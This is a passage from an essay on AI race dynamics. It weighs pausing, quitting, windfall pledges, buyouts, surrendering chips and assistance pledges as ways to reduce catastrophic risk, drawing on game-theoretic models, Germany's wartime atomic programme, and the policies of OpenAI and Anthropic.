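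These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, with a two-year delay, rational firms would always race if trust were below 38 percent. Even instant detection would not help firms in the original example if trust were below about 4.7 percent.

A promise to quit later reassures the leader much less than quitting does, because a developer that never intended to stop could make the same promise.

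### Pausing from behind

The argument for "pausing from behind", which concerns a pause rather than an exit, gives the trailing developer a reason to stop first. If it is going to lose anyway, it may as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. It therefore stops openly, and the leader, no longer afraid of losing, pauses to make its system safer.

The argument holds only if the trailing developer has practically no chance of winning, the danger is high, and a pause would reduce it. The trailing developer must also prefer the leader's victory to a catastrophe and expect to gain nothing by finishing second. This last condition might fail if a second-rate superintelligence could still protect its owner.

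The leader must be able to see that its rival has stopped. It must also be confident that it can pause without losing, even if the rival resumes, and it must value the reduction in risk more than the months it gives up. In a race with several developers, all but the leader would have to pause.

Pausing can be worthwhile even if the trailing developer has some chance of winning. Suppose the race carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and the trailing developer values its rival's win at half its own, so R is 0.5. If its pause leads the leader to spend six months on safety, and each month lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, the risk falls to 18 percent. Pausing is then worth 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 to the trailing developer. Racing is worth more only if the trailing developer's chance of winning is above 17 percent.

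Its author largely withdrew this argument in May 2026, for two reasons. First, a short pause seemed nowhere near long enough to work out how to keep a superintelligence under control. In the example above, if six months of work lowered the risk by only 1 point, the trailing developer would gain by pausing only if its chance of winning were below about 1.4 percent. Second, AI capabilities might jump suddenly, in which case a leader can't rely on a lead measured in months and a trailing developer can't be sure that it has lost.

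Both objections are strong against a short pause, but weaker against a permanent exit under every-contestant risk, because the case for that exit doesn't depend on the leader using the extra time well.

Trying to bring about these conditions can also backfire. A leader could make its rival's position hopeless by racing harder, but that would add to the danger it was trying to reduce. Cutting off the rival's chip supply would widen the gap without adding to that danger.

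### What the Allies made of Germany's exit

Germany's atomic programme shows how rivals can keep racing when a competitor drops out without telling anyone. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the American research in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. But *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, points out that Germany decided in 1942 against a programme like the Manhattan Project. German officials thought a bomb would take too much effort to build during the war, and they doubted that anyone else would manage it. At about the same time, the United States moved from research to production.

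The news took a long time to reach the people who could act on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made no great effort to alert the Americans, who didn't believe what they were told. British intelligence reached the same conclusion by the end of the year and passed it on. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the matter as settled. An American intelligence mission did not conclude that Germany had no bomb until November 1944, some 29 months after Compton's warning. Groves seems to have kept his doubts until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

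The Manhattan Project did not slow down. In early 1945 its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved the Los Alamos laboratory "into high gear", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the first test followed in July. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

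In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat explains why he left at the end of 1944 and why others stayed. His colleagues most often said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

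Slow detection therefore explains only part of what happened. By the time the Americans were sure that Germany was out, they had other reasons to finish. A German exit in 1942 might have mattered more if the Americans had known about it and believed it, because they had not yet committed themselves to production. But Germany was at war, had no intention of reassuring anyone and continued modest research on reactors. We can learn little from its case about how a leader would respond to an open exit that outsiders could check, but more about what a developer can expect if it quietly shelves its programme.

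### Sharing the winner's gains

A developer has less reason to try to come first if the winner has promised to give away much of what it wins. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers commit to donating a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity.

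Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let k measure how far the causes fall short of the developers' own wishes, where 0 means a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 1 − τk to the winner, and e(1 − τ) less than that to a loser. Dividing the difference by the value of winning gives the enmity that now governs the race:

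e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τk)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the second team is 0.2 behind and enmity is 0.5. The value of k, 0.2, is an assumption. The figures are newly calculated from the formulas of Bova and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Leader's safety | Value to leader | Value to second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Winner donates 25% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
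| Winner donates 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Winner donates 66% | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| No pledge, second team quits for good | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A large enough pledge makes the leader as safe as it would be if the second team quit, and the second team prefers the pledge to quitting. The leader would rather see its rival quit, but it still does more than twice as well with the 66 percent pledge as in the original race. At that level, the second team also has no reason to cut corners to win, so if it did quit, it would not be tempted to return once the leader relaxed.

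The pledge works by raising R relative to the value of winning, which also makes quitting more attractive under every-contestant risk. For a developer with a cumulative hazard of 0.05, a 50 percent pledge raises R from 50 to 72 percent of the value of winning. The developer then quits if its chance of winning is below about 13 percent, up from about 5 percent without the pledge.

Bova and colleagues find that developers benefit from signing in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is most dangerous. Developers also rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no one can enjoy the safer race without contributing.

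The causes that receive the donations matter as much as the size of the pledge. If developers regarded the donations as no better than a disaster, k would be 1 and the clause would have no effect on safety. Enforcement is a greater weakness because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognised, a developer that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay. The finding that developers rarely want to withdraw applies only before one of them has won the race.

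### Paying a developer to leave

A leader could also pay its rival directly. In the earlier example with cumulative hazards of 0.10 and 0.05, any payment between 0.07 and 0.13 would leave both better off. A cash payment makes quitting more valuable whatever happens afterwards. A share in the leader's winnings raises R, because it pays out only if the leader wins safely. In this example, a share of about 7 percent would be enough.

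A share of the prize has the advantage that the developer that left still wants the leader to be careful. It could also discourage that developer from returning, if returning meant losing the share. In the two-team example, the second team would leave even if it weren't paid, but the leader would have to offer it about 30 percent of the prize to make staying out as attractive as a surprise return. That would leave the leader with 0.7, compared with the 0.4 it could expect from the race.

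If several developers remain, however, each would prefer another to make the payment. The prospect of a buyout might also draw new developers into the race, most likely where entry is cheap. An agreement that pays a competitor to leave a market could well break competition law, so governments might have to approve it or make the payment themselves.

### Giving up the means to return

A developer that surrenders its chips makes its exit easier to see and harder to reverse. This would count as faster detection in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and as a wider gap between the leader and the developer that left in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the two-team example, returning would remain tempting unless the second team fell from 0.2 behind to at least 0.5 behind.

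The gap widens whether the chips go to the leader or to a hospital network or weather service, but the leader may also go faster if it gets them. Merely switching the chips off does much less. In Gan's scenario, a developer that paused for a year and kept buying chips could return with four times as much computing power.

Inspectors can more easily confirm that a known data centre has closed than that no secret one exists. Groves faced the same difficulty in 1944, when he had no evidence of a German bomb but could not rule one out. A developer that closes its data centres can also rent computing power, and it still has its researchers' knowledge. Giving up chips is therefore more convincing if training a leading system takes more of them than anyone could easily hide or rent.

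### Promising to help the leader

A trailing developer might promise to work for the leader instead of just leaving the race. Its help would widen the leader's lead over everyone else. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, widening the lead over the next rival from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. A developer that helps the leader also has less opportunity to rejoin the race secretly, because its staff and machines are busy with the leader's work.

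But helping the leader with capabilities has the same drawback as a merger. Helping with safety research avoids that drawback, as long as it doesn't free the leader's staff to work on speed.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the best-known promise to help a rival. It wrote that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

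The clause covers the easiest case, a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI would value that rival's win highly, so R is already close to the value of winning. OpenAI promised nothing about a rival it distrusted, although a race against such a rival may be more dangerous. It also left itself to judge whether a rival qualified, and a company that is about to lose could easily find fault with the winner.

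It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival still stands. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists the commitment as kept, along with the rest of the Charter, in a table in its *November update*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as more personal and political than the Charter, and says they emphasize preventing a few companies from concentrating power. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they don't mention stepping aside for a rival, and interprets the change as a reversal of the company's earlier position on competition. The omission does not by itself cancel the promise, but rivals would be unwise to rely on it. OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the clause.

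### Stopping when behind and stopping when ahead

Anthropic's policy deals with a developer in the lead. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles Tan's account of a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals.

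A developer that pledges to stop when it is behind gives up a chance of winning, but stopping removes the danger from its own work and eases the pressure on the leader. If it instead pledges to stop when it is ahead, it loses only time, at least while the lead lasts. This second pledge can slow the most advanced work, which a trailing developer cannot do by itself, but it has no effect in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

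The two pledges could work well together. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of the second developer and 18 months ahead of the third, and it regards six months as a significant lead. If the others keep working at the same speed, it can pause for six months before its lead becomes too small. If the second developer quits, it can pause for 12. The exit doubles the time available for safety work, even though it has no effect on the frontier at first.

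The leader's pledge to pause could also give the trailing developer a reason to stay in the race. If the trailing developer keeps racing while the leader pauses for six months, it will be only six months behind. By Gan's formula for a contest between two labs, its chance of winning would rise from 29 to 39 percent. With a cumulative hazard of 0.05 from its own work, it would quit only if it valued the leader's win at 0.88 or more, compared with 0.85 before. The leader could avoid this by pausing only after its rival has quit, but then the trailing developer would have to trust the leader to pause.

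Both pledges also depend on how each company measures the gap. A trailing developer can claim that it is still in contention, or a leader can claim that its lead is too small, and outsiders who can't see their unreleased systems would struggle to disprove either claim. An independent estimate would make both pledges harder to evade, but it would have to come before the companies were so close that learning the gap would make them race harder.
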